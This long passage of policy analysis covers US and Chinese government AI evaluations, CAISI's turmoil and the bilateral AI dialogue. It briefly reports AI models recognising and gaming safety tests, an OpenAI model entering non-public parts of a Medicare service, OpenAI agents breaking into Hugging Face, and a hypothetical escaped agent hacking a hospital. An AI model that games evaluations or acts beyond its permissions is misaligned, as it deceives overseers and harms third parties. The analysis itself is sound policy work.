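A Chinese laboratory could check part of this work on its own, because it has Kimi K3 and ExploitBench. It would need a copy of the simulated network to repeat the network test. Repeating the American scores would require the American models with their safeguards off, which developers supply to evaluators they trust. The laboratory couldn't check V4's scores on PortBench unless CAISI shared the questions. Secrecy keeps a test useful by preventing models from training on the answers, but it also means that a Chinese developer who doubts a low score has to trust CAISI.

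The findings on jailbreaking have better support than most, because CAICT independently reached a similar conclusion when it tested Chinese coding models. The two institutes used different models and requests, so their percentages are not directly comparable. But a Chinese government institute and an American one, with opposite reasons to bias the result, both found weak safeguards on leading Chinese models. In Haas's terms, these similar findings are better evidence of shared knowledge than anything the two governments have signed.

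The censorship scores differ from the other results because the US and Chinese governments disagree about what counts as failure, even though a Chinese laboratory could repeat the count. A Chinese developer that reduced its model's score on CAISI's test to zero might be unable to release the model in China.

Some of that test, however, concerns fact rather than national taste. The Just Security article mentions models that deny the Tiananmen Square massacre and models that present Beijing's territorial claims as settled. The denial is false by any ordinary standard of evidence, whereas the territorial claims are partly a legal and political argument. A Chinese scientist might privately agree with CAISI about the massacre but could not publish the result.

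Some findings involve both security and politics. According to the Just Security article, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the request mentioned a subject the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. A Chinese bank has as much reason to avoid flawed code as an American one. If evaluators presented the result as a software fault and left out the remarks about ideology, a Chinese laboratory could investigate it without embarrassment.

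### The view from China

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance between the two countries' top models at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. That sounds much smaller than eight months, but the two figures measure different things and could both be right. In CAISI's own report, V4 averages just two points behind GPT-5.5 on the three mathematics benchmarks but is 39 points behind on the hacking benchmark.

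A week after the Kimi K3 assessment, China Daily's *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026) argued that downloadable models make AI accessible to everyone rather than leaving it in the hands of large companies. This doesn't contradict what the British and American evaluators found, since the same model can help both a small business and a thief. The two sides can therefore disagree about the model without disputing each other's measurements.

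Chinese evaluators have also tested foreign models, in Shanghai AI Laboratory's red-line tests and on Concordia AI's monitoring platform, which covers the leading American developers. These projects seem a better basis for agreement than CAISI's reports, because they apply the same tests to every developer's models and no minister announced a winner. However, they are run by a laboratory and a social enterprise, neither of which has CAISI's official standing.

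Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the Chinese authorities had started to build a benchmark for problems such as data leaks and false answers. These problems overlap only slightly with CAISI's interests, so a Chinese model could do well on one government's tests and badly on the other's.

Evaluators in both countries also have to deal with models that can recognise tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, describes a research laboratory's finding that Chinese models went within a few months from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that the situation was probably fictional. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could get a reassuring score from both CAISI and CAICT.

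Outside tests matter more for Chinese models because their developers publish so few safety results that, for most models, foreign buyers have to rely on someone else's. SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, found published safety results for only 31 (3.6 per cent) of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, and only nine models had results by the day of launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately.

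### Tests as grounds for restrictions

The Just Security article proposes that the United States test every important Chinese model with its allies and publish the results quickly, as it did with Kimi K3. NIST would then turn the tests into a standard for a trustworthy model. NIST can't make a standard binding, but others can. Defence contracts, for example, now require contractors to follow NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive government information, which began as advice.

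The Commerce Department could then use the results to restrict Chinese models under its powers over foreign information technology. In 2024 it used them to ban the products of the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it prohibited a whole category, connected-vehicle technology from companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. A similar rule for AI could stop American firms from hosting certain models or sending data to Chinese services.

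Part of this argument is persuasive. A ban without published evidence would look arbitrary, and it couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded. Joint tests with Britain and others would make it harder for Beijing to dismiss restrictions as protectionism. The proposal would also hold American models to the same standard.

But the standard would include "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". A Chinese model that obeys Chinese law would probably fail that part however secure it was, so the result would be largely settled in advance. The article also recommends tighter export controls and sanctions to weaken China's AI developers. A reader in Beijing would reasonably conclude that the evaluators were collecting evidence for a decision others had already made.

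That is the main argument against using CAISI in this way. If a company can lose access to the American market because of a bad score, it has a strong reason to dispute the method and refuse evaluators early access. Chinese scientists who confirmed the score would be helping a foreign government punish a Chinese firm. Asia Society's analysts already consider CAISI "politically awkward" as a formal counterpart for China, because it has taken part in sometimes politicised assessments of Chinese companies.

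The harm may be smaller than this suggests, because CAISI was never neutral. Its written duties have included assessing "adversary" AI since June 2025, and Moonshot and DeepSeek don't give it privileged access that they could withdraw. It could still lose a reputation for accurate measurement, which it has partly earned by publishing results that didn't suit its own side. It could protect that reputation by reporting security tests separately from ideological ones and leaving trade recommendations to another office. Lutnick's 2025 announcement instead reported the two kinds of tests together and made recommendations about trade.

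### CAISI under pressure

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, but he was out within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns once it realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the department's account, which is that it chose someone else while Burns was completing the paperwork. If the Post is right, the centre will find it hard to recruit, since many of the people who understand the most advanced models learned about them at a few companies.

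The replacement was Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI expanded its testing agreements with developers in May and that Fall called independent measurement "essential". He resigned in July after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department described his appointment as temporary from the start and expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head.

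Trump signed the executive order of 2 June between those two changes. Anthropic had announced in April that it would limit the release of a model called Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and this alarmed some officials who had opposed regulation. An earlier draft of the order gave the government up to 90 days to examine a new model. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that Trump held that draft back because he worried it would make American companies lose their lead over China, and that the final order allowed 30 days.

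The order moved the most sensitive testing away from CAISI. It assigned the Treasury secretary and the directors of the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified hacking benchmark. The NSA's director decides when to share the resulting assessments with developers and researchers. CAISI still takes part, but it no longer decides who may see the results.

Later that month officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources and summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to the White House. According to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argued that open results help American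 researchers and that CAISI's public work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

The Kimi K3 assessment came out three weeks after his letter, so the pause had at least one exception, a report on a Chinese model. This one case doesn't establish a policy, but if CAISI published only the faults it found in Chinese models and kept its results on American models secret, the public record would be lopsided even if all its figures were correct.

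Control of the centre has moved towards the White House. As early as April, Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the two White House officials who received Budd's letter, to help run it, according to an account Reuters relayed in October. Some of the centre's work still reaches the public through partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that later that month the data company Scale, under its partnership with the centre, published DualChem, a benchmark to help agencies judge a model's chemistry risks.

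Most of these disputes were still open in the last accounts before December. The department had promised a successor within weeks, but none had appeared by early November. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the reports had stopped, and OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The Just Security article estimates that regular tests of Chinese models and the centre's other work would together cost $60 million a year, six times the centre's current funding. The House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would establish the centre in law and authorise funding. This would make the centre harder for a president to abolish but wouldn't by itself require anyone to publish its findings.

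## The US–China government dialogue

CAISI can test Chinese models without asking China, but the two governments have to talk if they want to act on the results together. They have held few official talks on AI. Diplomats, trade officials and the presidents led these talks, and the technical institutes hardly appear in public accounts of them.

| Meeting | Who led | Technical institutes | What the governments agreed on AI |
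|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | US: National Security Council and State Department. China: foreign ministry | None named | Nothing specific |
| Lima, November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | None named | People should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi | None named | To start a government dialogue |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | US: Scott Bessent and Jamieson Greer. China: He Lifeng. Then Trump and Xi | Unclear | To set up an incident channel and talk again in November |
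| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Unclear | People should be involved in major military decisions, according to Bessent |

### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold formal talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from several agencies, including the industry ministry, CAICT's parent. The article does not mention CAICT itself or the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI.

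The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American controls on chip exports. The two governments issued no joint statement and started no joint project. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a review from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, calls the outcomes "modest".

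There are two accounts of what went wrong. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, write that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the talks drifted into politics and trade. Asia Society instead describes the people who ran the channel as generalists without technical capacity or authority over advanced models. Asia Society's description seems more accurate, because although Chhabra and Center both had technology in their job titles, they made policy and didn't test models.

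Biden and Xi went a little further at their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026 Asia Society still considered this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. Neither side probably gave up much to reach it. MacCarthy and Schonander think each government already favoured the policy for its own reasons, and that they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Neither offered to let the other check its compliance, and either would be unlikely to open its nuclear command systems to foreign inspectors. The leaders did not need evaluators because they had not agreed to anything an evaluator could measure.

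### The restart in Beijing

The Geneva talks had no second round. The channel and the State Department post that Center had held both lapsed when Trump took office, and for more than a year the two governments argued mostly about chips.

MacCarthy and Schonander date the revival of interest to April 2026, when Anthropic held back its Mythos model. By July the company was letting 150 organisations in 15 countries use the model to protect their software, but none of them was Chinese. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese officials therefore had reason to worry about a model that their own institutes could not examine.

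Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in mid-May. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two leaders had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. The White House made no matching announcement, as CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* points out. The Next Web reported that the summit had produced no schedule, working group or signed text on AI.

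American officials spoke about the dialogue less formally. Trump told Fox News that "we want to have some guardrails", but said this was hard while the two countries were competing. Bessent, the treasury secretary, promised a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", which would include criminals and terrorists. This was narrower than the conversation about AI in general that Chinese officials had announced.

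### Trade officials and an incident channel

The next talks took place on 20 September in New York. China Daily's *China, US delegations hold trade talks in New York* (2026) names the leaders as Vice-Premier He Lifeng for China, and Bessent and Greer, the US trade representative, for the United States. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade negotiators were now handling AI, which diplomats had handled before. It isn't clear whether anyone from CAISI or CAICT attended.

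One advantage of this arrangement is that Bessent and He can both get decisions from their countries' leaders. But it also makes AI safety part of the same negotiations as tariffs, rare earths and chips. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week. A negotiator who wants something else badly enough may be tempted to withhold cooperation on safety until he gets it.

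In New York, Bessent proposed that the US and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Associated Press, *Bessent*, 2026). Three days later, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the UN Security Council for similar alerts. Their speeches could not have inspired the proposal, but the companies may have suggested it privately.

Trump and Xi then met in Washington. On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice). A few hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that AI should always be under human control. According to the Chinese summary, quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi offered to continue the dialogue and work with the US to prevent misuse. Roytburg thought Xi was echoing Bengio and other speakers at the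 Security Council the day before. But the committee led by Xue Lan of Tsinghua had used almost the same phrase in 2021, so Chinese advisers are at least as likely a source.

Both governments announced that weekend that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another exchange in November. China also announced a planned memorandum on preventing military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

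The two governments didn't agree on what to call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two sides had decided to refer to AI as "super intelligence". Asked about this on 26 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China "respects" the American wording, but kept saying "artificial intelligence". The difference could matter in practice, because "superintelligence" elsewhere usually means AI far more capable than people, and a Chinese official could argue that a channel for "super intelligence incidents" doesn't cover the models of 2026. Paul Triolo, a consultant, had expected the first meeting to settle terms such as what makes a model "frontier", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

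### Shenzhen and the November session

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to keep "human judgment firmly in command". A week later the governments had still not announced a date for the November session, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

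Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes two versions of the agreement. One requires people to take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other requires a person to be involved before any "major military operation" starts. An air force that let software choose targets during an attack ordered by a general would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. On 28 November, Udinmwen wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

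It is uncertain whether the November session of the dialogue took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, so the governments may count the presidents' conversation there as the session. They may instead have held an unannounced meeting of officials or delayed the session. If only the presidents talked, they probably did not compare methods for testing models.

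Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne mentions tariff cuts and a tariff truce as topics for that meeting but gives no agenda for AI. The missing details of the incident channel would be an obvious subject, though officials rather than the presidents would have to work them out.

### The expertise-authority gap

Asia Society argues that these meetings have produced so little because both governments split the necessary work among different bodies. To turn a promise about AI into practice, a government has to test models, judge what the results mean for security, weigh the effects on industry, negotiate abroad and get a decision from top leaders. In neither country does one body have both the ability to test a model and the power to act.

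| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Test advanced models | CAISI; Energy Department laboratories for nuclear risks | CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions |
| Assess threats to security | National Security Agency, cybersecurity agency, national cyber director | Ministries of state security and public security; the armed forces |
| Clear or restrict models | Commerce Department, through export controls | Cyberspace Administration |
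| Promote industry | Commerce Department, White House science office | Industry ministry, economic planning agency |
| Negotiate abroad | Treasury, State Department | Foreign and commerce ministries |
| Reach the leader | Bessent | Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff |

Suppose American and Chinese evaluators agreed that a model with a certain score on a biology test was too dangerous to release. CAISI would take the finding to the Treasury, which has little experience with AI and only a small staff for the talks. The Treasury would have to persuade the Commerce Department or the White House to act, and the company could still release the model if no law prevented it. In China, CAICT would have to go through the industry ministry to the Cyberspace Administration, which answers to a different part of the Party and government. The foreign ministry could announce China's agreement but could not order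 any of these bodies to carry it out.

The gap is narrowing in Washington, at least for hacking. The National Security Agency has technical experts, and since June 2026 its director has decided which models the voluntary testing scheme covers. But it is an intelligence service, and Asia Society doubts that it is a logical choice for early talks with China. The Energy Department's laboratories have a similar problem, because they do their nuclear tests in secret. So the best-connected American experts are largely those who can't show China their work. CAISI, which can publish some of its work, has been losing influence.

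Asia Society thinks no Chinese agency both specialises in judging the risks of the most advanced models and has authority over them. Chinese institutes don't seem to have the access to developers that CAISI has gained, or arrangements with the security ministries for testing models under classified conditions. The Cyberspace Administration can keep a chatbot off the market, but it has concentrated on content and data.

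The two governments also lack matching institutions, since CAISI is an agency and CnAISDA is a network that does no testing itself. If American officials chose one of its members as a partner, they might offend the ministries behind the others. Asia Society hopes the dialogue will push China to give a few of these members more power. CAICT may be the easiest match, since it belongs to a ministry and already tests models for hacking, but its experts would still have to rely on someone else's authority.

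Turnover among senior American officials adds a further difficulty. They change with each president, and sometimes much more often, so Chinese experts may have to start again with new people. Asia Society also reports that American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety specialists even when both attended the same meetings. This lack of engagement is due as much to choice as to gaps in how government is organised.

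### Mistrust and competition

A simpler explanation is that the governments don't trust each other and each wants to win. Asia Society accepts that these are the fundamental obstacles. It claims only that weak institutions explain why agreements stall even when leaders want them.

Several events show mistrust between the two governments. On 8 September, less than two weeks before the New York talks, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models by training on their outputs. China called the charge groundless (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department again tightened its restrictions on chips. Afterwards Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous"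 Chinese models.

Mistrust and politics also explain the timing of the talks better than bureaucracy does. Both governments had badly divided institutions in May 2024, when they held talks, and still had them in 2025, when they held none. By September 2026 the talks had resumed, even though CAISI had lost two directors in five months and the White House had taken over some of its work. A change of president explains the break, and alarm over Mythos explains the restart, much better than any change in the agencies does.

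In the US government, technical expertise and authority are most closely combined in hacking, but these better institutions have not made cooperation with China on hacking any easier. Asia Society also considers the subject especially sensitive. If the gap between expertise and authority were the main obstacle, hacking should be where the two governments find it easiest to cooperate.

But competition can also lead governments to talk. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, argued in July that talks let Washington see where Chinese AI is going, understand its vulnerabilities and learn "how to exploit it" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials presumably hope to learn about American AI in the same way. If both sides come mainly to gather intelligence, they could meet for years without agreeing on anything.

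People involved in unofficial talks put more weight on shared interests. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman, a participant, says that the dialogue rests on mutual interest because the governments do not trust each other. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua, similarly argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

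Mistrust and rivalry therefore probably determine whether the governments talk and which subjects they refuse to discuss. The expertise-authority gap helps explain what happens after they agree to talk. Leaders didn't need evaluators for the Lima statement, because it required no new procedure. An incident channel does require procedures, and two months after the summit the governments had published none. The two explanations overlap, since a government that distrusts its rival has little reason to give its best evaluators a mandate to work with the rival's.

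### What an alert would involve

If an AI agent escaped from an American company's test and broke into the computers of a hospital in Shanghai, the hospital's engineers would see an intrusion from American servers. Without a warning, Chinese officials could easily take it for an attack by the US government.

This is plausible. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026, though OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The same mistake would be much more dangerous in a Chinese ministry's system than in that of an American ally like Australia.

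Officials would first have to decide whether an event counts as an incident. Neither government has published a threshold. If the threshold were too low, officials would get constant messages about minor faults and stop reading them. If they waited for deaths or serious damage, the warning would often come too late to prevent a misunderstanding. They would also have to decide whether to include a criminal's deliberate use of AI, or only cases in which the system acted against its operator's wishes. Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving each side's own models, which leaves it unclear who would have to report an incident in which a criminal in a third country used a downloaded Chinese model.

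Technical institutes are well placed to write the definitions. They could ask American and Chinese evaluators separately which events from a set of past ones, including the break-in at Hugging Face in July, deserved an alert. Disagreements would show where the wording was too loose. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two sides should agree on classes of incident, contact points and emergency procedures.

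A company will usually know about an escaped agent before its government does. In the Shanghai example, the developer has the agent's records and can see which machines it reached, while CAISI may know nothing until somebody tells it. Lim and Kok's report lists a role for private companies as missing from the plan. Unless companies must report quickly, the American government could promise prompt warnings without having the information to provide them. Detection is even harder with downloadable models, because the developer can't watch what other people do with its model on their own computers. The victim, or the company that rents out the servers, would be more likely to notice.

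Someone must then decide to send the alert. Treasury led the American side of the talks, but the cybersecurity agency would be better suited to handle an overnight message about hacking. In China, the obvious choices include the Cyberspace Administration and the public security ministry. Public statements don't say who will staff the channel on either side. Lim and Kok note that in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. A direct line is useful only if the person who answers has the authority to reply and knows whom to contact.

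The sender's main task would be to make the message believable, because a government that had attacked deliberately would also say it was an accident. Chinese engineers could check the internet addresses, times and stolen passwords in the American message against the hospital's records. A match would show that the sender had real information about the break-in, but not that the break-in was an accident. The engineers might want the agent's instructions and a record of its actions, but the company would regard these as secret, and somebody could alter them before handing them over. If the American model was closed, the engineers could not run it themselves.

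The institutes could make this easier by agreeing in advance on a standard form for alerts. The form might list the affected systems, the type of model, what its operator had told it to do and whether anyone had stopped the model. The institutes could then practise with invented incidents, much as the seismologists practised on earthquakes. Drills would reveal mundane but important faults, such as a Chinese translation of "loss of control" that means mechanical failure.

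What the receiver should do next is also unsettled. Chinese officials might disconnect the hospital, ask for help or demand that the company shut down the agent. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without agreed criteria and responses, one side could still mistake a technical event for an attack. Help could also come from an unexpected source, as when Hugging Face used a downloadable Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that his staff had tried to use American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them.

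Institutes are therefore most useful before an incident, when governments have to write definitions and practise, and afterwards, when they have to work out what happened. Institutes can't authorise the call or decide whether to believe the answer. Even a well-designed channel wouldn't help prevent an agent from escaping.

### Exchanging tests before release

Bessent's plan to compare methods for testing models before release comes closer to prevention. But China's public summary of the dialogue, as described by EconoTimes, did not mention the subject, so the plan may so far be only an American proposal.

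MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended this kind of exchange in July. They wanted experts from government agencies to meet regularly and share their methods for three groups of risks: hacking, weapons, and failures of reliability that could damage vital infrastructure. Neither side would have to give anything up. They borrowed the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Under this approach, each country would adopt a safety practice because it helped at home, whether or not the other did the same.

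They thought this was about as much as anyone could hope for, and called a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines, which Triolo had suggested, too ambitious for the next phase. In September the governments agreed to set up a crisis channel anyway, though without red lines. A channel may have been easier to agree on because neither side had to show how it tests its models.

The danger in sharing test methods depends on what the experts share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall and colleagues (2025), considers the risks that joint work could advance dangerous abilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. They conclude that research on shared protocols and on verification (ways to check another party's claims about its AI) may be suitable for cooperation between rivals.

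By this standard, parts of Bessent's plan look fairly safe. American and Chinese evaluators could compare how many attempts they give a model, when they switch off its safeguards and how they report uncertainty. The Network has already published much of this. EconoTimes quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly suggesting that cooperation could start with limited technical information that reveals no sensitive details.

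Other parts are riskier to share. Methods for drawing out a model's best performance at hacking could help a spy agency as well as an evaluator. A reader could learn from test questions about making a pathogen. Results for an unreleased American model would reveal commercial secrets and perhaps a weakness in the model. Shared testing software could contain hidden code, so each side would want to inspect it before running it near a valuable model.

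Hacking is the AI danger the American government takes most seriously, but it can share little about how it tests for it because its benchmark is classified. CAISI's unclassified methods would be easier to share, if the White House let it take part. On the Chinese side, "testing before release" could mean checking whether a chatbot's answers satisfy the censors. Unless the agenda names particular dangers, the two delegations could describe their tests honestly and still learn almost nothing relevant to their own.

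MacCarthy and Schonander recommend keeping China's access to American models and its policy on open-source models out of the talks. This is sensible for a first meeting, but both subjects will be hard to avoid. Chinese researchers have argued that they can't properly assess a model without access to it, an argument that many people in Washington see as an attempt to get American technology. Evaluators who discuss what to test before a developer publishes a model's parameters will soon ask what happens if the model fails those tests.

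A useful first exchange could cover only models that are already public. Each government could choose one from its own country and explain which tests it ran before the model's release, who saw the results and what score would have led it to ask for a delay. The evaluators could describe the tests themselves, but they would need to bring somebody with authority to answer the other two questions. If neither side could name a score, both would at least know that they had no threshold to compare.
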